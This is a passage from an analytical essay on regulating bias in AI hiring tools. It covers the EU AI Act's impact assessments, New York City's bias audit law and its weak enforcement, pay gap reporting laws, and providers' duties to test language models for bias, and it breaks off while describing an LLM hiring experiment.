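If the warehouse concludes that a high risk would remain despite its safeguards, it must consult the data protection regulator before going ahead. The regulator has up to eight weeks to advise, can extend that by six weeks, and can forbid the processing. This is a stronger check than anything in NEPA. But the warehouse decides whether the remaining risk is high, so a firm that overrates its safeguards may never contact the regulator.

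Article 27 of the AI Act also requires a *fundamental rights impact assessment*, but from fewer deployers. Gill-Pedro (2025) explains in *Fundamental Rights Impact Assessments in the EU's AI Act* that the European Commission's proposal contained no such duty. The European Parliament wanted to impose it on every deployer of a high-risk system, but the final text mostly covers public bodies and private firms that provide public services. It also covers firms that assess people's creditworthiness or set prices for life or health insurance.

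The Rotterdam warehouse would therefore not have to carry out such an assessment, although the Act treats recruitment as high-risk. The city council would have to do so if it used the same tool to hire clerks. Gill-Pedro attributes the difference to the state's primary responsibility for human rights. That is a reasonable basis for starting with public bodies, but it leaves the warehouse's applicants facing the same risk from the same software without an assessment.

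The deployer must describe how, when and how often it will use the system, who is likely to be affected, and the specific harm they might suffer. It must also describe how humans will oversee the system and what it will do if the harm occurs, including how it will handle complaints. It can reuse an earlier assessment for a similar case and build on its data protection assessment instead of repeating it. It then notifies the *market surveillance authority*, the national regulator that enforces the AI Act. It does not have to wait for approval, and Article 27 sets no level of risk at which it must abandon the plan. Disability campaigners have criticised the final version for not requiring real engagement with the people affected.

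Gill-Pedro nevertheless sees the duty as important because Article 27 sets a minimum. On this reading, a council could carry out a stricter assessment than the Act requires and reject V's tool. V could not complain that the council had obstructed trade in a lawful product, because a decision not to buy falls outside EU law. Courts are unlikely to test the argument before the high-risk duties begin. If the argument is right, the assessment may be most useful for giving a reluctant public body a documented reason to refuse.

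### What the provider has to check

V has its own duty under Article 9 to run a risk management system. It must identify foreseeable risks to fundamental rights when customers use the tool as intended or misuse it in reasonably foreseeable ways. Gill-Pedro calls this an implicit rights assessment and finds the two duties similar as written. But V has to consider employers in general, before it has met most of them, while a council knows which jobs it is filling and who usually applies.

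V also has considerable influence over the scope of its own inquiry. The consolidated text published by Osborne Clarke defines a system's *intended purpose* by the provider's own instructions, sales materials and technical documents. If V markets its tool for warehouse jobs, it can concentrate on those. It must still consider foreseeable misuse, including misuse that arises when people or other AI systems behave in predictable ways. An employer might, for example, use the tool for office jobs. An employer that changes the tool's purpose altogether may itself become a provider under Article 25.

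A bad finding has more definite consequences for V than for a deployer. V must reduce each risk until it can judge the remaining risk acceptable, and it must test the tool against metrics and thresholds it set beforehand. The Act does not set these thresholds. V might decide that capable women should pass at no less than 90% of the rate for capable men, measure 92% and record a success. A competitor might choose 75%. For most of the listed uses, including recruitment, the provider also certifies its own compliance, so no outside body has to agree that the threshold was strict enough.

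Article 10 requires V to look for bias in its data and to ensure that the data is relevant and sufficiently representative of the people on whom customers will use the tool. Looking for ethnic bias usually requires data on ethnicity, which the GDPR treats as especially sensitive. Under the 2026 amendment, Article 4a permits the use of such data for this purpose, but only when strictly necessary.

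V may use sensitive data to correct bias only under strict conditions. It must first establish that other data, including synthetic or anonymised data, would not be enough. It must pseudonymise the sensitive data where it can, control who has access, and record why it needed them. It must delete them once it has corrected the bias or the retention period ends. It may not pass them to anyone else.

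This last condition protects applicants, but it makes it harder for M, V and E to investigate together. If E collects applicants' ethnicity under Article 4a to test V's tool, it cannot send V the individual records that might show where the bias comes from. It could presumably send the overall pass rates, as long as they don't identify anyone. A test for a gap between men and women does not raise this problem, because the GDPR does not class a person's sex as sensitive data.

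Technical standards are the remaining possible source of a numerical limit on gaps between groups. Two European standards bodies, CEN and CENELEC, are drafting standards to support the Act, including one on managing bias. Once the Commission publishes a reference to such a standard, a provider that follows it is presumed to meet the corresponding requirement. The Act does not require the drafters to set a maximum gap. An international technical report on bias in AI, ISO/IEC TR 24027 (2021), describes several fairness measures but sets no required score for any of them. The European standard will probably also explain how to choose and document a measure, and leave V to set the limit.

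Gardhouse, Oueslati and Kolt (2026) warn in *Regulating AI Agents* that this much discretion, together with industry's part in writing the standards, could weaken the Act's constraints on AI agents, systems that carry out long tasks with little supervision. They also argue that the Act assumes a system's risks stay fairly stable after deployment. If an agent searches for candidates, contacts them and adjusts its own approach, V's original assessment could be out of date within weeks. V must keep monitoring its product, and E must report risks it notices, but neither duty helps much if E doesn't measure results by group.

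### Does required planning change results?

The best evidence that requiring organizations to assess and plan can improve outcomes comes from pollution regulation. In the 1990s, 14 American states required factories to study their use of toxic chemicals and plan how to reduce it. In Massachusetts, a planner licensed by the state had to certify each plan, but the factory did not have to carry it out. In *Are Management-Based Regulations Effective?* (2007), the economist Lori Bennear compared factories in these states with factories elsewhere, using data on about 31,000 plants.

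Bennear found that the planning laws reduced reported toxic releases by roughly 30%. The effect lasted about six years after a state adopted its law and then was no longer statistically significant. Factories may have made the cheap improvements first and then run out of them, or the plans may have become routine.

Some of the improvement may not have been real. Factories reported their own releases and could stop reporting a chemical once they used less than a certain amount. Bennear later estimated that this threshold might account for up to 40% of the reported decline in Massachusetts. But publicity alone cannot explain why factories with planning duties did better, because federal law required all the factories, in every state, to publish their releases.

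Fairness planning may not work as well as pollution planning. A factory that wastes less solvent saves money, so planning can help its owner find changes that are worth making anyway. An employer that learns its software rejects too many women may have to pay to replace it without saving anything. Pollution can also be measured in pounds, while V can choose among fairness measures that conflict. In 2003 the legal scholar Cary Coglianese and the political scientist David Lazer recommended management-based regulation for cases where firms differ widely and regulators find results hard to measure. AI fits that description well, but the strongest evidence for this kind of regulation comes from pollution, where results were much easier to measure.

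Employment offers a closer comparison. Alexandra Kalev, Frank Dobbin and Erin Kelly studied 708 private workplaces from 1971 to 2002 in *Best Practices or Best Guesses?* (2006). They combined employers' workforce reports to the federal government with a survey of when each workplace introduced its diversity measures. This let them track how the make-up of management changed after a workplace adopted a measure, while allowing for lasting differences between workplaces.

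Measures that made someone responsible for progress had the broadest effects. After an employer set up a diversity committee, the odds that a manager was a Black woman rose by about 27%, compared with 19% for white women and 12% for Black men. Diversity training and diversity ratings in managers' evaluations, which try to change individual attitudes and behaviour, had the least effect. They worked better where an employer had also made someone responsible for progress.

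These gains were small in absolute terms. If Black women held 2% of management jobs, a 27% increase in the odds would raise their share to about 2.5%. The figures are also averages for the years a measure was in place, so they do not show whether its effect faded. Employers chose when to act, so a workplace that set up a committee may have been about to change anyway.

In a companion study, Kalev and Dobbin found that federal compliance reviews, in which officials examined a contractor's employment practices, had stronger and longer-lasting effects than lawsuits. They attributed this to the reviews changing employers' routines. In January 2025, President Trump revoked the order that imposed affirmative action duties on contractors, so the federal government has largely given up this form of enforcement.

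The sociologist Lauren Edelman doubted that courts could reliably tell whether a programme worked or was only for show. Employment law was vague about what compliance required, so employers created policies, grievance procedures and equal opportunity offices to show good faith. As these became common, judges gradually began to accept them as evidence of fair treatment. Edelman called this process *legal endogeneity*, because the organisations subject to a law help shape its meaning.

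Edelman and colleagues tested the idea in *When Organizations Rule* (2011) on a random sample of 1,024 federal employment discrimination opinions from 1965 to 1999. They recorded whether judges mentioned an employer's procedures, treated them as relevant, or inferred from their mere existence that the employer had not discriminated. This last kind of deference became more common over time. The study could not show how often the judges were wrong, since it examined opinions and not workplaces. Still, employers have little reason to make a grievance procedure effective if judges never check whether it is.

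Since two Supreme Court decisions in 1998, an employer can often avoid liability for a supervisor's harassment if it took reasonable care to prevent and correct harassment and the employee unreasonably failed to use its complaint procedure. The AI Act could also give procedures a role in discrimination liability, without any judge intending it. If V followed a technical standard, it would be presumed only to have complied with the Act, but a court hearing a discrimination claim might treat a certified tool as fair.

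### When an assessment can stop a system

Direct evidence on AI is thin, partly because the EU's high-risk duties do not yet apply. One detailed case comes from Amsterdam, which spent years building software to select welfare applications for fraud investigation. Eileen Guo, Gabriel Geiger and Justin-Casimir Braun described the project in *MIT Technology Review* in June 2025. The city consulted experts, tested for bias and found that an early version wrongly flagged too many migrants, so the developers adjusted the training data. In a live pilot in 2023, the software instead wrongly flagged too many Dutch nationals and women, and the city abandoned it.

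An assessment made only before launch would have missed the final problem, because earlier tests had looked satisfactory. Amsterdam stopped the project itself, so an outside veto is evidently not always necessary. But the city was working in the aftermath of the Dutch childcare benefits scandal, and an advisory council that included welfare recipients had opposed the software. A private employer testing a ranking tool would face much less scrutiny and would usually have bought the tool to save money.

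For an employer like that, someone who does not benefit from the system needs the power to reject an assessment. Canada gives this power to the Treasury Board only at the highest level of risk. European data protection regulators also have it, but they may never hear of a case unless the deployer admits that a high risk remains. After *Seven County*, American judges will use it sparingly when they review environmental impact statements. Article 27 does not require anyone to approve an assessment before deployment.

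Publication can partly make up for a missing veto, because it lets rivals, journalists and affected people challenge a doubtful score. It works best when the document contains a result that outsiders can check. A rejected applicant could use a published pass rate for each group to support a claim, but would learn almost nothing from a statement that V "considered the risk of bias".

Even a public, independently reviewed assessment may change nothing if the deployer can note the problem and proceed anyway, as the Forest Service could have done with the deer. Canada attaches consequences to its risk score, but that score measures how much harm a system might do rather than how it actually treats different groups. Article 9 comes closer to attaching consequences to actual treatment, because V has to set a threshold before testing and improve a tool that misses it. If an independent assessor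 could reject V's threshold as too lax, and V could not sell the tool until it passed, the duty would constrain V in practice. It would also be close to an outcome standard, because the assessor would decide for each product the question that the legislature left open.

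## Published bias audits without a pass mark

A legislature can also require a firm to measure its results by group and publish them, without making any particular result unlawful. New York City took this approach to hiring software. Since July 2023, an employer there may use such software only if an outside auditor has tested its results by group within the past year (a *bias audit*). The employer must post the figures on its website. It can keep using the software however bad the figures are, unless another law forbids it.

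### What New York City requires

New York City's *Local Law 144 of 2021* (2021) applies to software that uses machine learning or similar statistical methods to score, classify or recommend job applicants, or employees seeking promotion. The software must "substantially assist or replace" human discretion. The city's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection (DCWP), which enforces the law, defined that phrase narrowly in its rules, to cover only employers that rely on the software's output alone, give it more weight than any other criterion, or use it to overrule a conclusion reached on other grounds.

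Suppose E opens an office in the Bronx and hires for it with V's tool. E needs an audit if the tool's ranking counts for 40% of the decision and two other criteria count for 30% each, but not if all three count equally. A small change in the weights can therefore exempt an employer from the law, and a manager who reads the rankings without fixed weights may not know whether the law applies. The law does not cover software that searches for people who have not yet applied.

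For a tool that selects applicants, the auditor calculates the impact ratio from the four-fifths rule, which compares each group's selection rate with the highest group's rate. The auditor does this for sex, race and ethnicity, and combinations such as Black women. The city does not require figures on age or disability.

For a tool that gives scores, the auditor instead uses the share of each group that scored above the median for all applicants, which may be far from the employer's cut-off. Suppose V's tool scores 1,000 men and 1,000 women, and 500 of each score above the median. The ratio is 1.0. If E interviews only the top 200, and these are 150 men and 50 women, the selection rates are 15% and 5% and the ratio is 0.33, but E would still comply by posting the ratio of 1.0.

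An auditor may also leave out the ratio for a group that makes up less than 2% of the data, though the summary must still give the group's size and rate. In the city's own example of a selection tool, the only ratio below 0.80 is 0.789, for Native American women. An auditor could omit that ratio because only 17 of the more than 2,500 applicants are in the group. Leaving it out is sensible with so few people, but audits may never give a useful figure for the smallest groups.

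E must post the audit's date, the source of its data, each group's size, rate and ratio, the number of applicants whose sex or race was unknown, and the date E began using the tool. E may instead post a link to another website with this information. At least ten business days before using the tool, E must tell applicants who live in the city that it will use the tool and which qualifications and characteristics the tool assesses. A general notice on E's website is enough. The notice must explain how to request a different selection process, but the rules do not require E to provide one.

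The fine is up to $500 for a first violation and between $500 and $1,500 for each later one. Each day of using an unaudited tool is a separate violation, so thirty days of use would cost at most $44,000. Each failure to notify a candidate is also a separate violation, so failing to notify hundreds of applicants could cost an employer much more.

DCWP handles only missing audits and notices, and refers complaints of discrimination to the city's Commission on Human Rights. JD Supra's *The Impact of New York Anti-Discrimination Amendments on AI Use* explains that employers in New York can be liable for disparate impact when they use AI, and a low published ratio could help an applicant bring such a claim to the Commission. E therefore has a reason to want a good ratio, but also a reason to conclude that Local Law 144 does not apply to its tool.

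### How pooled data can hide one employer

Many employers have too few applicants for a reliable audit, so the rules let an auditor combine data from several employers that use the same tool. The table shows a possible result of combining data from two employers.

| | Men selected | Women selected | Impact ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Employer A | 500 of 1,000 (50%) | 500 of 1,000 (50%) | 1.00 |
| Employer B | 40 of 100 (40%) | 20 of 100 (20%) | 0.50 |
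| A and B together | 540 of 1,100 (49.1%) | 520 of 1,100 (47.3%) | 0.96 |

Employer B selects women at half the rate it selects men. If the tool treated men and women alike, a gap that large would occur by chance only about once in 500 times. Yet both employers can post the pooled ratio of 0.96, because employer A has ten times as many applicants. Even if B had rejected every woman who applied, the pooled ratio would have been 0.93.

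Pooling can also produce a gap that no single employer has. Suppose one employer considers 900 men and 100 women and selects 80% of each group, while another considers 100 men and 900 women and selects 20% of each. Each employer has a ratio of 1.0. Together they select 74% of the men and 26% of the women, a ratio of 0.35. This could easily happen because the city lets auditors combine data from employers that hire for different kinds of job.

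B may rely on a pooled audit if it has never used the tool, or if it gave the auditor the data from its own use. The second condition protects B's applicants less than it seems, because the auditor does not have to report B's results separately. Even an employer with three years of adequate data of its own may post the pooled figure if it gives the auditor that data.

If there is too little real data for a statistically significant audit, the auditor may use *test data*, which can include invented applicants. The summary must explain why the auditor used test data and where it came from. The city sets no other requirements for test data and lets the auditor decide what counts as statistically significant, but it forbids auditors from using software to guess applicants' race or sex.

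### What researchers found in the audits

For *Null Compliance* (2024), Lucas Wright and colleagues had 155 students search the websites of 391 employers soon after enforcement began. The students found audits from 18 employers and notices from 13. The researchers could not tell how many of the others had broken the law, a situation they called "null compliance". An employer that posted nothing might not use hiring software, or might have decided that the law did not cover its software, and it does not have to disclose which.

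NYSSCPA's *New York City's Law for Disclosure of AI in Hiring Falls Short* (2024) quotes the researcher Jacob Metcalf as saying that employers have "almost unlimited discretion" over whether the city's AI hiring law covers them. Consumer Reports' *New Research* makes the same criticism of the final version of the rules. An earlier version would have covered most AI hiring tools.

In *Auditing the Audits*, Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues (2025) examined all 116 audits they could find up to early November 2024, in 44 reports. The audits covered about 2% of Fortune 500 companies. By an industry estimate, more than 98% of the Fortune 500 use applicant-tracking software, though not all of that software would need an audit.

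Three-quarters of the reports used data from real applicants, 16% used test data, and the researchers could not tell which kind the rest used. Some auditors working with test data produced applicants' scores with a random number generator, so those scores do not show how a tool treats real people. In 62% of the audits, the researchers could not identify the job the tool was for.

They also found signs of pooling. Audits posted by JetBlue, Citizens, Pfizer and Burlington for tools made by HireVue, a hiring software company, probably included results from the same analyses. The rules may well allow this, but a rejected applicant at one of these companies cannot tell from the audit how that company's applicants fared.

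At least one impact ratio was below 0.80 in 53% of the audits, always in a comparison involving race. This is compatible with the earlier study's seemingly more reassuring finding that 96% of the 386 ratios it collected were above 0.80, because an audit can contain twenty or more ratios. If each of twenty ratios had an independent 4% chance of falling below 0.80, slightly more than half of all audits would contain at least one that did.

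The reported ratios may also be wrong, because 83% of the audits lacked the race or sex of some applicants. Suppose a tool passes 50% of men and 90 of the 200 applicants known to be women (45%), for a ratio of 0.90. Another 60 applicants did not state their sex. If all 60 were women and the tool rejected them, the women's pass rate would be 90 out of 260, or 35%, and the ratio would be 0.69. If all 60 were women and the tool passed them, the ratio would be 1.15.

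Gerchick and colleagues applied this method to the published audits. If all the applicants whose race or sex was unknown belonged to the group in question, 70% of the ratios could have been below 0.80, though the researchers accept that this is unlikely. If those applicants had the same mix of race and sex as the others, the share would still be 28%. One auditor declared that tools had "passed" even when it lacked this information for most applicants, and the researchers found no published audit in which it had failed a tool.

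Columbia News Service reported in *City’s Law on AI Hiring Tools Prompts Wary Employers to Step Back* (2024) that some employers stopped using the software in response to the law, even though nobody was enforcing it. This is probably the law's clearest effect on hiring. Whether it helped applicants depends on whether the people who replaced the software were fairer, and the audits cannot show that because they cover only software.

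### How the city enforced the law

In December 2025 the New York State Comptroller, who audits public bodies, called DCWP's first two years of enforcement "ineffective". DCWP had found one problem in the audits of 32 companies, while the Comptroller's staff found at least 17 possible problems in the same audits, according to DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026).

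Timko and Schmidt, in *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements*, say that the 17 potential violations concerned the quality of the audits, the independence of the auditors, the data and methods, and the public posting. Some of these may turn out to be lawful. Timko and Schmidt's firm, DCI Consulting, performs bias audits and had conducted those behind a fifth of the reports that Gerchick and colleagues studied.

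DCWP had taken its 32 companies from research by Cornell University and the American Civil Liberties Union, which listed employers that had published audits. The comparison therefore shows that DCWP checked published audits badly, but it does not cover employers that published none, who probably account for far more violations.

DCWP relied mainly on complaints to find violations, and it received only two about hiring tools in the period, according to Hoodline (2026), a local news site. One reason may be that complaints did not get through. When the Comptroller's staff tested the city's 311 helpline, 75% of their calls never reached DCWP, and an adviser told one caller to complain to the employer. A better helpline would only partly solve the problem, because applicants usually learn about a tool from the employer's notice, and those who never got one may not know they have anything to complain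 about.

Mayuga (2025), in *Testimony of Commissioner Vilda Vera Mayuga*, told the city council that DCWP was not an expert in AI or discrimination and had received no new resources for the law. That explains some of the failure, but the Comptroller found that the agency also made little use of the technical help available from the city's technology office.

DCWP agreed to adopt ten of the Comptroller's thirteen recommendations in full and one in part. It promised clearer complaint instructions, staff training, better tracking, technical advice and closer checks of audits. It declined to study why complaints were so rare, to set up ways to find violators nobody had complained about, or to investigate all 17 potential violations. It said there was no evidence of widespread non-compliance, though an agency that waits for complaints is unlikely to find such evidence.

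DCWP has since gained a new commissioner and more staff. Levine (2026), in *Testimony of Commissioner Samuel A.A. Levine*, reported a record 561 authorised posts in May, of which 409 were filled. His long list of recent enforcement actions did not mention Local Law 144. In August, Cunningham and Witt (2026), in *Regulating AI in Employment Decisions*, still said only that tighter enforcement could follow if DCWP carried out the recommendations.

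There are signs that it may. WilmerHale's *Don't Try This in New York City* (2026), published in November, lists algorithmic decisions among Levine's early priorities, reports a new research and analytics division, and advises companies to inventory their hiring tools. The New York City Department of Consumer and Worker Protection's complaints page, *Automated Employment Decision Tools (AEDT)*, now says which violations people can report and how to report them online, points the Comptroller had found unclear.

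A bill pending in the city council would create an office to take complaints about AI and recommend enforcement, and the City of New York's *Local Law 25 of 2026* (2026) requires a study of how automated tools affect employees. Employers would still decide for themselves whether they need an audit.

Two states have since regulated hiring software without requiring audits. Cunningham and Witt explain that since January 2026, Illinois has prohibited employers from using AI that has a discriminatory effect and has required them to tell employees that they use AI. Connecticut will require notices from October 2027. A Connecticut court hearing a discrimination claim may consider whether the employer tested for bias, so employers there will have some reason to commission audits voluntarily.

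### Who owes the audit and who has the data

Local Law 144 makes E responsible for ensuring that the tool is audited. DCWP's guidance states that the vendor "is not responsible for a bias audit of the tool". V may hire an independent auditor and supply data from its customers, but it does not have to. The law gives M no duties, even though a bias in M's model could affect every tool built on it.

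E may be unable to meet this duty alone. V may hold the scores and know how the tool works, while E is more likely to have any answers applicants gave about their race and sex. If V will not cooperate, E must find another way to get an audit or stop using the tool. V therefore has the same commercial reason to help as the facial recognition vendor in *Bridges*.

But V benefits from an audit that lets all its customers keep using the tool, and a pooled audit does that well. V has little reason to point out that one customer's ratio is 0.50, although it might face a discrimination claim of its own, as the software company Workday has. The employer may not want to know either, since a bad figure would help anyone who sued it. Local Law 144 lets E decide whether it needs an audit and then post an average that may conceal its own results.

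The rules do require the auditor to be somewhat independent of E and V. She cannot have helped to develop or distribute the tool, work for E or V during the audit, or have a financial interest in either. But she does not need DCWP's approval, and E or V can choose her. An auditor who wants to be hired again has a reason to avoid harsh judgments, even if she follows every rule.

### Pay gap reporting in Britain and Denmark

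Publishing figures has changed results elsewhere without a pass mark. Since 2017, employers in Great Britain with at least 250 employees have had to publish the mean and median gaps between men's and women's hourly pay every year, along with bonus gaps and the share of women at each level of pay. A gap is not unlawful in itself, because equal pay law compares men and women who do equal work.

Jack Blundell compared employers above and below the 250-employee threshold in *Wage Responses to Gender Pay Gap Reporting Requirements* (2021). Reporting narrowed the gap by about 1.6 percentage points, mainly because men's pay fell relative to men's pay at smaller employers. Women's pay did not noticeably change. In *Pay Transparency and Gender Equality*, Emma Duchini, Stefania Simion and colleagues, including Blundell, estimated that reporting closed 19% of the gap, again by slowing the growth of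 men's pay.

Denmark passed a law in 2006 that required firms with at least 35 employees to compile pay statistics by sex for occupations in which they employed at least ten men and ten women. *Do Firms Respond to Gender Pay Gap Transparency?* (Bennedsen et al., 2022) compared firms just above the size threshold with slightly smaller ones. The gender pay gap at the firms covered by the law fell by about two percentage points, or 13% of its earlier level, mostly because men's pay grew more slowly. These firms' wage bills fell, but so did their productivity, and their profits did not change.

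Suppose men at a firm earn £20 an hour and women earn £17, a gap of 15%. Without reporting, everyone would have received a 3% rise. With reporting, the firm still gives women 3% but gives men only 1.4%, so men now earn £20.28 and women £17.51. The gap has fallen to 13.7%, although women earn no more than they would have without reporting.

Reporting does not always narrow pay gaps. In Austria, a 2011 law required larger firms to give employees or their representatives confidential reports on pay by sex. In *Does Pay Transparency Affect the Gender Wage Gap?*, Gulyas, Seitz and Sinha (2023) found no discernible change in men's or women's pay, and could rule out that the gap had narrowed by more than 0.4 percentage points.

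| | Who must report | What they report | Who can see it | Effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Great Britain | Employers with 250 or more employees | Their own pay gaps, by set formulas | Anyone, on one government website | Gap narrowed by 1.6 points in one estimate and 19% in another |
| Denmark | Firms with 35 or more employees and enough men and women in an occupation | Their own pay by sex and occupation | The firm's employees | Gap narrowed by 2 points, or 13% |
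| Austria | Firms above a size threshold | Their own pay by sex and job group | Employees or their representatives, in confidence | None found |
| New York City | Employers whose use of a tool meets the legal definition | The tool's impact ratios, often pooled | Anyone who can find the right web page | Unknown; some employers stopped using the tools |

A regulator in Britain can use staff numbers to identify which employers must publish a pay gap report, so a missing report suggests a breach. In New York, whether an employer needs a bias audit depends on how heavily it relies on a tool's score, and outsiders cannot see that. British employers calculate the pay gap from their own payroll using the same formulas, so a reader can compare two banks. But two banks' bias audits may cover different tools or years, or include data on other firms' applicants.

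Publicity may matter as well. The British figures are all on one website, which makes it easy for newspapers to rank employers, and Duchini and colleagues found suggestive evidence that employers under more public scrutiny narrowed their gaps most. But publicity cannot be the whole explanation, because the Danish figures had an effect even though they stayed inside the firm. Austria's figures were also internal and had no effect. Employees who see the figures may put pressure on their employer, but these studies do not show when that pressure works.

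Gerchick and colleagues recommend that employers submit audits to the enforcement agency, which would publish them together in a standard format, and that old audits stay online. This would make New York's law more like Britain's, but readers would still see pooled figures, and employers could still decide that the law didn't require them to do an audit. To fix those problems, the city would have to require every employer above a certain size that uses software to screen applicants to publish its own selection rates at the cut-off it uses.

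An employer can also change pay more directly than it can change the results of a tool it bought. In the earlier example, E interviewed 60 men and 36 women from equal numbers of applicants. It could equalise the rates by interviewing 48 of each, which would mean 12 fewer men get an interview, or by interviewing 24 more women, which would take more of its managers' time. Since E is not allowed to favour women directly, it would have to change a criterion for everyone, and if that criterion is built into V's tool, E needs V to change it.

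## What a provider can be required to do when it cannot foresee the use

Unlike New York's audit law, the October 2025 proposal by Raman and colleagues would give M its own duties, which it could meet without knowing what its customers are doing. Like most researchers in the field, they hold that fairness depends on context. The groups to compare and the errors that do most harm vary with the decision, and a general-purpose model has no single context. They would therefore have the law specify what information firms must gather and share, and leave the choice of remedy to people who know how someone is using the model.

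### Duties to study and disclose

M would have to study how its own choices affect fairness later on. It might ask which biases last from early training into the finished product, which kinds of further training reduce them, and whether its safeguards still work when someone tries to defeat them. A provider that could not afford this research would have to disclose more so that outsiders could do it instead.

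M would also have to disclose which firms it supplies and in what fields. If E's female applicants do badly, M, V and E can each blame one of the others, and a regulator that does not know V built its tool on M's model may never investigate M. Customer lists are commercially sensitive, so the proposal would let M give them to a regulator or certification body instead of publishing them.

Deployers, which here include V, would disclose what they use the model for, whether they have modified it, how the system uses people's past interactions to personalise its answers, and which social groups its users belong to. The last item suits a chatbot better than a hiring tool, because the user of V's tool is a recruiter at E, while the person at risk of unfair treatment is the applicant. In hiring, the duty would have to cover the people a system assesses as well as its users.

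Deployers would also evaluate their systems at three levels. Speech recognition software, for example, makes more mistakes with speakers of African American English. A tester can find this at the *model level* by running recordings through the software. At the *system level*, a court might put the faulty transcripts into its records and rely on them. At the *society level*, someone would need more than recordings to determine whether such mistakes, added up over many courts, leave Black people with worse access to justice.

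Raman and colleagues recommend evaluating systems before and after release, on real and synthetic data, using both internal and external evaluators. User reports, for example, catch obvious failures but miss patterns that a rejected applicant cannot see from her own case.

They do not ask M to disclose its training data or how it *fine-tuned* its model (trained it further for particular tasks or behaviour). Firms often treat these as trade secrets, and nobody yet knows how to predict fairness from them. They also would not limit regulation to models that needed a lot of computing power to train, because even a simple formula can discriminate severely when a bank uses it to decide on loans. They would instead consider how severe the harm could be, whether people can avoid the system, how many people it affects and which groups bear the burden.

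### The case against requiring a "debiased" model

A legislature could instead order M to remove bias from its model before release. Early drafts of the EU's AI Act took a similar approach, requiring the data behind high-risk systems to be "free of errors and complete". The final version added "to the best extent possible". Raman and colleagues think this change acknowledges that nobody can eliminate social bias from a general-purpose model, because what counts as bias depends on the use.

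They also argue that removing bias can make a model less useful. Many old American property deeds contain clauses that barred people of certain races from owning or occupying a home. A language model can help officials find these clauses, but one trained to avoid racist language might be unable to. In their view, M should still fix clear and serious problems, such as a dataset in which every depiction of a group is offensive.

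The deeds are a good argument against making a model avoid a subject, but a weaker one against making it treat people alike, because a model could recognise a racist clause and still give the same score to two job applications that differ only in the applicant's name.

*Let's Unlearn Stereotypes Before Decision-Making* (Arzaghi, Dehghanpour Farashah and colleagues, 2025) illustrates the difference with an experiment on three models. The researchers asked questions such as who often has difficulty repaying a loan, with "women" and "men" as the possible answers. Google's Gemma gave the stereotyped answer an average probability of 81%. A standard unlearning method lowered this to 0%, which reversed the bias. The researchers then added a penalty for any gap between the two answers, which brought the figure to 45%, and the model still predicted ordinary text as well as before. Their method aims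 to balance a model's associations rather than delete them, though they did not test it on property deeds.

### What a provider does not know

When M says it cannot foresee the use of its model, it may mean it does not know who is using the model, for what purpose, or what effect that use will have. Each kind of ignorance justifies different limits on M's duties.

M has never heard of E, which is normal for a supplier. M can still test how its model handles job applications, just as a carmaker tests brakes without knowing who will drive the car.

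M may also not know that anyone uses its model for hiring, though this is harder to believe if M is a large provider that runs the model on its own servers. Raman and colleagues cite an Anthropic study that used millions of conversations to find out which economic tasks people performed with its Claude models, and an internal OpenAI study of whether its chatbot responded differently to users from different backgrounds. A provider that lets people download its model cannot see their requests, and a contract may forbid M from looking at its customers' data. Even then, M can infer from the statutes regulating AI in hiring and lending that some customers probably use its model for these purposes.

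Finally, M may know that employers use its model but not whether women pass E's screening at a lower rate than men. That depends on V's instructions, E's cut-off, the job and the applicants. M can run experiments to reduce this uncertainty but cannot eliminate it, much as the rail regulator in *Seven County* could estimate emissions without knowing which refinery would take the oil.

The argument against prescribing outcomes for a provider is that it does not know what effects its model will have. That does not excuse it from testing uses it knows are common. A law could therefore require the provider to test its model on hiring and lending and report the results, without setting a score the model must reach.

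### Does bias carry over?

M's tests are useful to V and E only if a bias in M's model remains after V adapts the model. V might write instructions for the model (*prompting*) or fine-tune it. The *bias transfer hypothesis* is the idea that bias survives such changes. Most early studies found little support for it when they fine-tuned older language models.

*Bias after Prompting* (Sivakumar, Mackraz and colleagues, 2025) tested four newer models of the kind that power chatbots on 3,160 sentences in which "he" or "she" refers to one of two people identified by occupation, such as a mechanic and a receptionist. For each of 40 occupations, it measured how much more often the model chose that occupation when the pronoun was "he" than when it was "she", first using the probabilities the model assigned to possible next words, and then using its answers to a question in a prompt. The two sets of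 scores correlated at 0.94 or higher, where 1 is a perfect correlation. The correlation stayed at or above 0.90 when the researchers varied the worked examples in the prompt, including examples that contradicted the stereotypes.

A high correlation shows that the pattern of bias persisted, but it doesn't show how large the bias was. If a prompt halved the bias for every occupation, the correlation would be exactly 1. The largest model's average bias fell from 22% to 10% when the researchers asked it directly. In a separate test, the correlation was at least 0.98 for age but as low as 0.42 for nationality. M's results might therefore be a reasonable guide to V's tool on age but not on nationality.

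Fine-tuning seems to weaken the connection further. Arzaghi and colleagues fine-tuned their debiased models to predict people's income, employment and credit risk. In Meta's Llama, debiasing had cut the gap between the stereotyped answer and its opposite by 89%. The table shows the difference between the rates of positive predictions for men and women after fine-tuning.

| Prediction | Original Llama | Debiased Llama |
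|---|---|---|
| Earns more than $50,000 | 30.8 points | 30.3 points |
| Has a job | 5.1 points | 4.5 points |
| Credit risk | 5.0 points | 11.8 points |

Across all three models and several measures of fairness, debiasing helped in 23 of 27 comparisons, but usually only slightly. The fine-tuning data are probably part of the reason. If more men than women in the data earn over $50,000, the model will learn that difference however carefully M removed stereotypes beforehand. M's work cannot replace V's testing of the finished tool.

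A bias can also depend on how someone words a question. Vo, Dang and colleagues (2026), in *Deep and shallow biases in language models*, studied arbitrary choices, such as which butterfly a model names when asked for a random one. They asked 4,442 such questions 30 times each, then put each question into 30 everyday scenarios, such as choosing a butterfly for a birthday invitation. Across four models, only about a quarter of the strong preferences remained after the rewording.

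They also followed one model, Olmo 3, through its training, because its developer had published each stage. Preferences that survived rewording affected 9.8% of questions after the initial training and 12.6% at the end. Preferences tied to a particular wording rose from 8.0% to 38.9%. Bias between groups of people, such as job applicants, may behave differently from preferences about butterflies. But the results suggest that M should test a use with many different prompts, because V will write its own.

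Researchers cannot reliably trace bias from training data to a finished model. *Position* (2026), a paper on the science of AI training, reports that no known method makes a model depict women in an occupation at a chosen rate. Including women in the training data at that rate is not enough. This supports the proposal that providers should do more research, and is also a reason not to prescribe the make-up of their training data yet.

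### Language models as recruiters

Researchers have already run the sort of hiring test that a law might require of M. In *Can LLMs Hire Fairly?*, Gao, Jiang and Yan (2026) adapted a well-known method for detecting discrimination by employers, which is to send out pairs of applications that differ only in the applicant's name. They created four pairs for each of 6,006 real American job advertisements, giving one applicant in each pair a distinctively Black name and the other a distinctively white name. They then asked 14 models whether to invite each applicant to a phone interview.

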